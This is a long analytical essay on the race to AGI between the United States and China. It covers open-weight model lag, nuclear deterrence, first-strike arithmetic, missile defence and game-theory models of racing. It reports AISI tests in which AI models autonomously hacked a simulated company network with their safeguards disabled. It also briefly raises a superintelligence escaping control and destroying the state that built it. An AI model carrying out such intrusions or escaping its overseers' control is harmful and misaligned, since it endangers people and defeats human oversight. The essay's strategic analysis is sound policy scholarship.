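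*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures, based on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagship releases that Raschka lists trailed by 71 to 130 days, with no steady trend. The measured gap is smaller just after a strong open release than just before the next one.

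Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. A one-month rise is too small to show that the followers are falling further behind. But if METR is right that progress has sped up, a four-month lag now represents more progress than it did in early 2025. Epoch AI likens the recent average gap to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

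In July 2026 Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, estimated that Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, had cut the gap from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five. He credited the company's good execution of known methods, such as better data, algorithms and training environments, rather than one clever shortcut.

The gap seems somewhat larger in cybersecurity, the capability that matters most to a rival government. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. It scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the leaders had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

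The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, where it matched closed models four months older. The lag was closer to seven months on a simulated company network, where an attack involves 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. If it holds up, followers are further behind at sustained, independent work than at isolated problems, and sustained work is what a state would want from AGI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found the same model about four months behind in cybersecurity but six months behind overall, so cybersecurity may not be where followers trail most.

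All these lags are short for companies with so little compute. A tenfold difference in spending equals about twenty months of growth at Anthropic's rate, but Zhipu's models trail by only about a third of that. The comparison is crude because the spending figures include the cost of serving customers, but it suggests that followers have gained a great deal from efficient methods, copying, or both.

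### Why public scores can understate the gap

These comparisons date a closed model from its public release, though its developer may have had it for months. If a leader finishes a model three months before releasing it, and the follower releases its own at once, a measured lag of three months means an actual lag of six. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Followers can hold models back too, though a company that gives its weights away has less to gain by waiting.

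The error can also grow just as the leader pulls away. If the leader stops releasing its best models, the public frontier stops advancing and followers appear to catch up. Something like this may already have begun, if Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's acceleration shows mainly in its unreleased models.

Published test scores can also mislead, because developers can tune a model to questions that anyone can read, and a developer trying to build a reputation has good reason to do so. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, used eight benchmarks with private questions and nine with public ones. Open-weight models trailed by eight to ten months on the private benchmarks and by four to six on the public ones. The sample was small, with about 110 results, but tests on practical work support the same conclusion. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch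 AI tested models on its own office work, open-weight models struggled even with well-defined jobs such as coding, where closed models did best. A government that judged a rival by published scores might therefore think the race closer than it is.

### Invention and adoption

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding questions whether being first matters much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a general-purpose technology changes the balance of power when a country spreads it through its whole economy, which takes decades. He thinks this matters more than where the technology was invented or which country dominates the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across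 American manufacturing, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan excelled at memory chips and consumer electronics, but American firms used computers in a wider range of industries, and the United States kept its lead.

On this view, a government should worry less about which laboratory is six months ahead and more about how many of its firms can use what the laboratories produce. Followers may do well on that measure. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and that most corporate work does not need the smartest model. The ranking exaggerates their share because, as Epoch AI points out, most people who use Claude do not reach it through OpenRouter. But it does show that cheap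 models can be widely used while trailing the best by months. Mueller's scenario, in which China comes second but adopts faster, relies on the same reasoning.

AGI could speed up its own adoption. People took a generation to redesign factories around electric motors, but AGI could do much of the equivalent work itself by rewriting software, redrawing procedures and training staff. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagined a "drop-in remote worker" that a company could bring in much like a new employee, with less trouble than weaker AI tools require. Faster adoption would make a head start worth more, because six months is a quarter of a two-year process but only a sixtieth of a thirty-year one.

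The reply is persuasive for work done on computers, but much less so for work that needs new machinery, a regulator's approval or a general's trust. It also applies to the follower, whose economy would adopt AGI just as quickly once it had its own. By then, though, the number of AI workers each country could employ would depend on how many its chips could run. A country with good models but few chips might match its rival on every benchmark and still have far fewer AI workers.

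Ding's cases concern economic strength that countries built up over decades. They are a poor guide to what would happen if a leader used a few months' advantage to develop weapons, because it could do so without waiting for the wider economy to adopt the technology, and its rival would have little time to catch up.

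## Could the leader overpower a rival with nuclear weapons?

Even a state far ahead in AI has to be careful with a rival that can destroy its cities. Anyone who expects AI to give the leader a decisive strategic advantage therefore has to explain how it would overcome nuclear weapons. Amadori and colleagues collect some of the boldest claims. Aschenbrenner wrote that the leader's military advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compared a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, who had no means of striking back at Spain.

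A state would have a decisive advantage over a nuclear power only if it could reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to a level it could accept. Patell and Guest think many demanding technical conditions would have to hold for this to happen. They report that Coates finds a decisive advantage unlikely for that reason, in a paper that was still unpublished when they wrote in February 2026. The paper's conclusion adds little until others can examine the reasoning.

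### What nuclear weapons protect

A country has a secure second strike if enough of its weapons would survive any attack to do unacceptable damage in return. The United States has bombers and keeps missiles in hardened silos and on submarines. Russia and China have all of these, plus missiles on large trucks that can move around the country. Britain relies on submarines alone.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, make the most detailed case that deterrence will survive AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, they describe how the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack limits even a much stronger opponent. The United States has an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's and far superior conventional forces. It still cannot make Russia give way on matters Russia considers vital, because Russia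 can always raise the risk of nuclear war. Disputes between nuclear powers depend less on which side is stronger than on which side cares more and will run the greater risk.

This protection covers only vital interests. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat credible. A state with AGI might win one conventional war after another in third countries while its rivals' nuclear arsenals stayed intact. Goldstein and Salib conclude that if the United States lost the AGI race, it would lose the power to police the globe but could still defend its own territory. Ending America's global policing role would be a very large prize for China, close to what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance. To gain a decisive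 advantage, China would also have to disarm the United States, block its retaliation or get it to give in without a fight.

### How good would a first strike have to be?

Suppose the rival has 300 warheads, about half of China's arsenal, and an attacker has a 0.99 probability of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker's chance of destroying them all is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If the probability for each warhead rises to 0.999, that chance rises to about 74%, which still leaves about a one-in-four risk that at least one survives. Destroying 95% of the arsenal would be a major success by the standards of ordinary war, but it would leave the rival with 15 warheads.

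| Probability of destroying each target | Warheads surviving, on average | Chance that none survives: 300 targets with one warhead each | Chance that none survives: 30 targets with ten warheads each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 15 | 1 in 5 million | 21% |
| 0.99 | 3 | 5% | 74% |
| 0.999 | 0.3 | 74% | 97% |
| 0.9999 | 0.03 | 97% | 99.7% |

The last column matters because states often keep many warheads together. Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry as many as 200. Grouping gives the attacker fewer targets to destroy, but if the attacker fails to destroy even one, many warheads survive.

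The outcomes may not be independent either. One attack on the links that carry launch orders could disable many weapons at once. If it had an even chance of disabling the whole force, the attacker would have at least an even chance of escaping retaliation, whether the rival had 30 warheads or 3,000. In the extreme case, all 300 warheads share a single point of failure. The strike then destroys all of them 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time it destroys none and the attacker faces retaliation from the entire arsenal. The average rate of destruction is the same as before, but the chance of destroying every warhead is 99%, compared with 5% if the outcomes were independent.

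An attacker's own methods can also fail against many missiles at once, for example if the plan relies on one way of tracking them and the rival has learned to fool it. A government that doesn't know how closely these failures are linked cannot tell whether the 5% or the 99% estimate is closer to the truth.

### New weapons and attacks on command systems

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the research organisation RAND suggested in 2025 that AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon". In *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) gave a US Senate subcommittee the example of a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not retaliate with one of its own. The victim in this example would still have its missiles, though.

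Other suggestions target the missiles directly. Aschenbrenner imagined superintelligent AI finding an enemy's nuclear weapons with new sensors and disabling them with billions of tiny drones. For such a weapon to be decisive, the leader would have to design it, build it in quantity and put it in place before the rival could copy or counter it. It would then have to work the first time, against every part of the arsenal. *Against racing to AGI* adds that a weapon able to overwhelm a country that had only today's AI might fail against one whose AI was only slightly behind the leader's. Nobody can rule out a weapon that hasn't been described yet, but a government has no way to estimate when it would arrive or how well it would work.

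Cyberattacks are easier to assess because AI systems can already carry them out. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. AISI had spent five months building the network with a security firm and had not deliberately left a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newest model typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both successful models formed hypotheses, tested them and made their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in these tests.

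The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, models are improving quickly. No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

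A nuclear command system is a much harder target than a company. The American one consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and command posts, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy expects states to protect these networks with several independent channels, different software and their own AI defences. An attacker would probably need access long before the strike, and a defender who discovered the intrusion might take it for the start of a war. Goldstein and Salib add that the weapons themselves are not networked and can work with technology from the 1950s, though the systems that transmit launch orders may be more exposed.

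Cutting off a country's leaders from its nuclear forces may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may contain an order to retaliate. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to ensure retaliation if its leaders were killed. Winter-Levy still considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to affect nuclear command, mainly because delaying a response would give the attacker more time to find hidden weapons.

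### Finding submarines and missile trucks

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and the boats are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from many sensors, but the leader would need to build and place enough sensors to cover the ocean, including waters the rival controls.

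AI is better suited to finding missile trucks. The United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training a model to recognise them. Better analysis could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search and strike.

The states that own these weapons would respond, and they can build decoys, cover roads with netting, and move launchers faster or more often. They can also use false sounds to hide submarines. Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that much of this is cheap and needs no advanced AI, so a follower could protect its arsenal without matching the leader's models. The attacker has to defeat every one of these measures, because the defense succeeds if even one of them saves a few warheads.

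But states do not always adapt in time. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy says this never gave the United States the ability to disarm the Soviet Union. Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks it came closer than people realise. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* cites a secret 1983 American study which found that, under generous assumptions, a new missile might let the United States destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

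Pimpale also argues that a surprise attack in peacetime would avoid most of the search. Russia and China normally keep their missile trucks in garrisons and most of their submarines in port, so the attacker would have to find only a few submarines at sea. This helps the attacker more than any single improvement in sensors, but it works only if the victim suspects nothing. A government that believed a rival's AI was about to make its deterrent useless would have good reason to send the trucks and submarines out. A surprise attack is the easiest way to gain a decisive advantage from AI, but it becomes less likely to work as more governments come to expect such an advantage.

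### Missile defence and the price of weapons

A missile defence that could stop the surviving warheads would make an imperfect first strike much less risky. If the strike has a 99% chance of destroying each warhead and the defence stops 90% of the rest, each warhead has a 0.1% chance of getting through. For an arsenal of 300 warheads, the chance that none gets through rises from 5% without the defence to 74% with it. Pimpale therefore sees missile defence as the part that makes the plan viable.

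Present missile defences are far from able to stop a nuclear rival's retaliation. Pimpale counts 44 American interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. Firing three at each of 15 surviving warheads would take 45, one more than the United States has, and would stop all 15 only about a quarter of the time. That estimate assumes that misses are independent and the rival uses no decoys, which are usually cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might block North Korea's long-range missiles but certainly not Russia's.

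Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive, and expects AI to change that. If the leader could automate most design, testing and administration, it could afford fleets of surveillance satellites, underwater drones and interceptors by the mid-2030s. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads, which Pimpale thinks might reduce the deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make political leaders more willing to consider such an attack.

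The argument depends on how much an interceptor costs compared with the missile it stops. Pimpale supposes that a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor to stop it costs $10 million. The defender must then spend ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spends on missiles. If AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, stopping a missile would cost less than building one.

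That example needs a hundredfold fall in cost. The article's forecast is a tenfold fall, which would leave the two sides equal. Tenfold is still a lot to expect from automating office work. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development and another 21% to 22% on administration and sales. If AI made all of that free, total costs would fall by about half to two-thirds. To reach tenfold, the companies would also have to cut their production costs by roughly 70% to 80%.

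Part of that could come from cheaper components. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price pays for design and testing, which are spread over few units. Military equipment also involves more paperwork than commercial equipment. So a tenfold fall is conceivable, but the accounts by themselves support a forecast of only a two- or threefold fall.

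Pimpale thinks a superpower could eventually afford about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, estimates that it would take more than 1,600 to reliably stop one North Korean Hwasong-18, since most interceptors are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. If both figures are right, Pimpale's fleet could stop at most about sixty such missiles launched together from one area, and far fewer of a faster type. That might be enough to stop the missiles that survive a successful first strike, but not a full arsenal. A rival could also deliver warheads in other ways, such as with the nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing.

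Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to build all this, and that the current American lead over China is seven months. Unless the lead grew, China would have comparable AI long before the system was ready. Pimpale expects leads to grow as laboratories become more secretive and AI does more of the research, and argues that better AI would let the attacker overcome each countermeasure faster than the defender could devise the next. If AI progress keeps accelerating, the necessary models may also arrive before the mid-2030s. But building factories and launching rockets would still take time, and a rival could watch thousands of interceptors going into orbit.

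The plan is therefore more credible against a country with no serious AI industry than against one that is months behind. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly concludes that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent even if it won the race to AGI, because China could use its own AI to build new weapons and protect its existing ones. Smaller nuclear powers would be much easier to disarm.

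### Would a leader take the risk?

Nobody could test a disarming strike in realistic conditions. An attacker can practise against models of a rival's command network, but secrecy limits how accurate those models can be. The attacker also cannot rehearse destroying every submarine at once. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system knew the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to trust the system, believe that the plan would work and then launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union even when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

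Strategists disagree about how many surviving warheads would be too many. Most academics who study deterrence think that a strike which destroyed 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve nothing useful, because the remaining 10% would devastate the United States. The American government has long held that limiting the damage matters, and that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If a leader thinks this way, a strike that would destroy 295 of 300 warheads could seem worth considering in a desperate crisis. Threatening such a strike might also help the United States in a dispute. The leader can use technology to estimate how many warheads are likely to survive, but deciding how much damage is unacceptable is a political judgement.

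Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less confident about a very fast transition, in which AI goes from below human level to far above it in weeks or months. Deterrence would then depend on whether rivals could adapt as quickly as the leader turned its new AI into military advantage. A leader that used AI to analyse intelligence it already had would leave few visible signs, so a rival might not know that its missiles had become easier to find. The leader's armed forces would still need time to test the results, change their plans and prepare an attack with no room for error. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect these delays to last even if many technical obstacles disappear, but they want governments to take seriously the possibility that the leader could attack before its rivals adapt.

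### Outgrowing a rival

A leader might not need to attack. Tom Davidson has argued that a country with advanced AI could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output, and AI and robots then double its output every year while everyone else's stays the same. After five years it produces about 91% of the total. But if the others start growing at the same pace a year later, its share rises only to 40% and stays there. A short lead therefore brings a limited gain when growth is steady. It brings a much larger gain if each doubling takes less time than the last, because the leader's share keeps rising until growth slows.

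For this to produce dominance, the leader would also have to use its wealth to make the rival obey. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a scenario in which the United States and China cover their interiors with self-replicating factories while Russia, with almost no AI industry, is left with nuclear weapons as its only source of influence. The leader could then make a series of demands, each too small to justify a nuclear war, and use AI-written propaganda to persuade the rival's elite that resistance was hopeless. The essay points out that the Soviet Union collapsed without a military defeat, partly because of the economic strain of competing with the United States.

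The Soviet example supports only part of the argument. The state collapsed, but Russia kept a huge arsenal and can still refuse American demands on matters it considers vital. North Korea is an even harder case. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over it and still have little power to coerce it. Small demands are risky too, since the leader cannot know which of them the rival will treat as a threat to its survival. The leader could outgrow a nuclear rival and leave it poor, isolated and perhaps vulnerable to collapse, but this would take time and might not happen.

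### When a state loses confidence in its deterrent

A state may change how it handles its nuclear weapons long before anyone can disarm it. Horowitz (2026), writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, finds that nuclear powers seem more likely to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation when they lack confidence in their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, despite recent assurances from several governments that humans will stay in charge.

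Goldstein and Salib expect threatened states to consider similar measures. The United States might let more people order a launch, in case drones killed the president. Other countries might build systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly tells them not to, or threaten to ruin the global climate by setting off a hidden stockpile on their own territory. Missile defence would be useless against that last threat, because the weapons would never leave the ground.

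Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive, but they also worry about the same measures. Trucks carrying nuclear missiles are more likely to have accidents if they drive faster to avoid tracking, and submarines that communicate less to avoid interception are harder to call back from a mistake.

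## How the expected prize produces a race

For AGI to start a race, each government only has to expect that coming first is worth much more than coming second, even if AGI would not defeat nuclear deterrence. Both governments may hurry even if they know that haste is dangerous and would prefer that everyone go slowly. Game theorists have built several small models of how this happens, with different results on whether the danger itself can stop the race.

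### The RAND model

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) imagine two countries that each choose a pace without knowing the other's choice. They can go at a baseline pace, taking time to reduce risks, or accelerate and put less effort into reducing them. Exactly one country reaches AGI first and gains *A*, while the other gains *B* from using the AGI its rival built. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents shared risks such as losing control of the AI or a war between great powers.

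Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. Two cautious countries can each expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. A country that accelerates alone can expect 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, minus *c*, and its cautious rival can expect 44 minus *c*. If both accelerate, neither gains an advantage and each can expect 60 minus *c*.

| | Both cautious | Accelerates alone | Cautious alone | Both accelerate | Stable outcomes |
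|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *B* = 20, *c* = 10 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 | Both accelerate |
| *B* = 20, *c* = 25 | 60 | 51 | 19 | 35 | Both cautious, or both accelerate |
| *B* = 80, *c* = 10 | 90 | 84 | 76 | 80 | Both cautious, or both accelerate |

When *c* is 10, a country with a cautious rival gets 66 by accelerating and 60 by staying cautious. If its rival accelerates, it gets 50 by accelerating too and 34 by staying cautious. So each country accelerates whatever it expects the other to do, and each gets 50 when it would have got 60 if both had stayed cautious. This prisoner's dilemma arises whenever the expected gain from accelerating alone, before subtracting *c*, is greater than *c*. That gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 16 here.

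When *c* is 25, accelerating alone brings only 51, so neither country has a reason to abandon mutual caution. But mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that slowed down alone would get 19 instead of 35. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will bear *c* whatever it does, so *c* doesn't affect its choice. No level of danger can therefore stop a race between two countries that are each certain the other is racing.

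Most governments would be uncertain, so the danger does matter to them. Under these payoffs, caution is better if the chance that the rival is also cautious exceeds 16 divided by *c*. This threshold is 64% when *c* is 25 and 16% when *c* is 100.

A smaller gap between first and second place also removes the dilemma. If *B* rises to 80 and *c* is 10, accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by only 4, which is less than *c*. Mutual caution becomes stable and worth 90 to each country. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a voluntary arrangement with a similar result, in which the leader shares technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

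The RAND model doesn't include espionage, but it can be extended to do so, because successful theft can act like a higher *B*. A country that can copy the winner's AI loses less by coming second, so it has less reason to hurry. If both countries expect to be able to steal, and this raises *B* from 20 to 80 for each, the dilemma disappears, as in the last row of the table.

If just one country can steal, the race continues. The other still gets 20 for second place, so with *c* at 10 it accelerates whatever its rival does. The thief then accelerates too, because that gives it 80 instead of 76. Mutual caution would become stable only if theft also reduced what the victim gained from winning, in this example from 100 to below 70. Theft might also increase *c*, because two countries could then be running the same hastily built system.

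AGI takes years to develop, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until it arrives, and both benefit from lesser AI in the meantime. Each can promise to stay cautious and threaten to accelerate permanently if the other breaks its promise. Suppose a round without AGI gives each country 3 if both are cautious, 2 if both accelerate, and 4 to a country that accelerates alone. With *c* at 10 and a 50% chance of AGI in each round, keeping the promise is worth 63 and breaking it 61. If the chance of AGI is 90%, keeping the promise is worth 60 and breaking it 65. The threat works only if each country can tell when the other accelerates and will probably have another round in which to respond, so restraint is hardest to maintain when both governments think AGI is close.

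### What the RAND model leaves out

Real countries are not equally placed. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race in which one state starts ahead and racing carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. They find that under some conditions the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking the leader by cutting corners. Both are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is more reassuring about some laggards. It finds that if hostility between the two sides is only moderate, or the laggard has little capability, the laggard deploys a risky technology only if it draws level with the leader.

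Abraham and colleagues also assume that both governments agree about the prize and the danger. If one thinks *c* is 10 and the other thinks it is 25, the first will accelerate whatever the other does. The second, if it realises this, will accelerate too, because it prefers 35 to 19. So one complacent government is enough to start a race, even if its rival is alarmed.

They also assume that acceleration is dangerous. Sarah Kreps, in a collection with colleagues, argues instead that faster development could make relations between states more stable. If this benefit were large enough to make *c* negative, both countries would be right to accelerate and there would be no dilemma. Abraham and colleagues consider this case and find it implausible.

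In the RAND model, AGI is certain to arrive. Roussel and colleagues find that moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing rational in more cases, because neither side can be sure a sprint would succeed. A government convinced that AGI is coming therefore has more reason to race than one with doubts, even if both value the prize equally.

The countries in the model also cannot attack each other. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), begins with a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both choose sabotage. The paper then adds decisive new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a first strike, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that repeated play can support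 restraint. Whether repeated encounters build trust depends on what the rivals can do to each other in each one.

### Does a bigger catastrophe slow the race?

In the RAND model, a large enough danger makes mutual caution possible, but Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that danger does not slow a race already under way. Tan adapts real-options theory, which economists use to work out when a company should make an irreversible investment.

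Two states are nearly ready to deploy AGI, and each compares going first with coming second. Deployment costs *I*. With probability π the AGI is safe and produces a value *V*, of which the second state receives a share *S*. Otherwise both states suffer a disaster that costs each of them *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

- First: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Second: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The disaster term is the same in both payoffs, so it drops out when a state compares them. Suppose *V* is 30, *I* is 10, π is 0.8, *S* is 0 and *D* is 100. The first state to deploy can expect −6 and the second −20, so each would rather deploy first even though it expects a loss. If *D* doubles to 200, the payoffs become −26 and −40, and going first is still better by 14.

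Tan calls the range of *V* in which this happens the "suicide region". With *D* at 100, it runs from 12.5 to 37.5. Below 12.5, the prize is too small to justify the cost of deployment, and above 37.5, deployment has a positive expected value even after accounting for the disaster. Doubling *D* raises the upper limit to 62.5, because a bigger disaster makes deployment a bad bet in more cases without making either state less eager to go first.

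In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence differs from the AI race because a state that does not launch a first strike can expect peace to continue. The more destructive a nuclear war would be, the less attractive it is to start one. In the AI race, waiting does not protect a state, because it suffers the same disaster if its rival's AGI goes wrong.

This reasoning leaves out the outcome in which neither state deploys, which in the example is worth 0 to each, better than −6. Tan omits it because the model describes a race in which the rival accelerates by default, whereas Abraham and colleagues describe countries that have yet to choose. If both states can hold off, the size of the disaster matters again. A state that could deploy first should wait if it thinks the chance that its rival will also wait is above 70%, or above 35% when *D* is 200. Tan's conclusion is correct for a government that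 is sure its rival is about to deploy, but the case for it weakens quickly once the government has doubts.

Tan also finds that sharing the prize would eliminate the suicide region, much as a higher *B* removes the dilemma in the RAND model. With *D* at 100, the second state would need to be guaranteed 40% of the value. A promise that large would be hard to believe if the state making it expected that, once it had AGI, no one could enforce the deal.

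### Do the reasons for racing defeat themselves?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the usual reasons for racing but argues that they are also reasons not to race. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their survival first. If so, a state that was losing the race would have reason to attack the leader's project. Rivals may also keep pace by stealing the leader's work, but preventing theft would give them more reason to use force.

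A leader that avoided war would still have to control the AI it had built. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress, so a decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it if it escaped control.

Katzke and Futerman add a danger that the RAND model does not treat separately. Whoever controlled such a system would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. An American victory might therefore destroy the democracy the United States had entered the race to protect.

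Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it believes the other will too. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read by the usual convention, their printed table reverses the last two figures, but the text makes the intended order clear.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. They therefore think that imperfect checks on an agreement could be good enough.

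The 11% figure comes from invented payoffs, and the argument depends on mutual restraint being worth far more than winning. But the assumption that makes superintelligence so dangerous also makes winning the race more valuable and losing it more frightening. In the RAND model, doubling both *c* and the gap between *A* and *B* leaves the same outcomes stable. Katzke and Futerman's argument holds only if the danger grows faster than the prize, and they cannot measure either.

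Another of their examples shows why a cautious state might still race. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. Suppose it also considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction. A government concerned only with national survival would build it. It would hold back if it thought China's chance of building one was below 10%, which is why verification matters so much to their case.

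*Against racing to AGI* points out that no state is guaranteed to race, and that by racing a state may convince its rival that mutual restraint is impossible. A government that races because it expects its rival to race can therefore make the rival more likely to do so.

### Is it safer to know how close a rival is?

The earliest of these models, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), suggests that ignorance can be safer. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. Safety runs from 0 to 1, and the winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

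Each team's capability falls at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters more and cutting corners gains a team less. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (μ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
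| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because teams can see when the race is close. A leader far ahead of its nearest rival can afford to be careful, but one that is barely ahead has to give up almost all safety precautions to stay ahead. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability cannot adjust their precautions to how close the race is.

Public knowledge is not always worse than private knowledge, as the last row shows. A team that knows only that it is weak takes the same risks no matter how far its rival trails it. More competitors usually make things worse. With five teams instead of two, the figures in the first row rise to 60%, 67% and 67%.

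Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They find that public knowledge of how far along each state is makes the race safer than private knowledge does, unless small leads are very likely to decide it, because states may discover that they are far apart and then compete less. Their example is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists favoured speed over safety partly because they did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail.

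The danger of knowing too much about a rival therefore depends on whether a lead of a few weeks in developing AGI could secure the prize. People who expect AGI to give a decisive strategic advantage are more likely to think it could, and for them, good intelligence about a close rival could make the race more dangerous.

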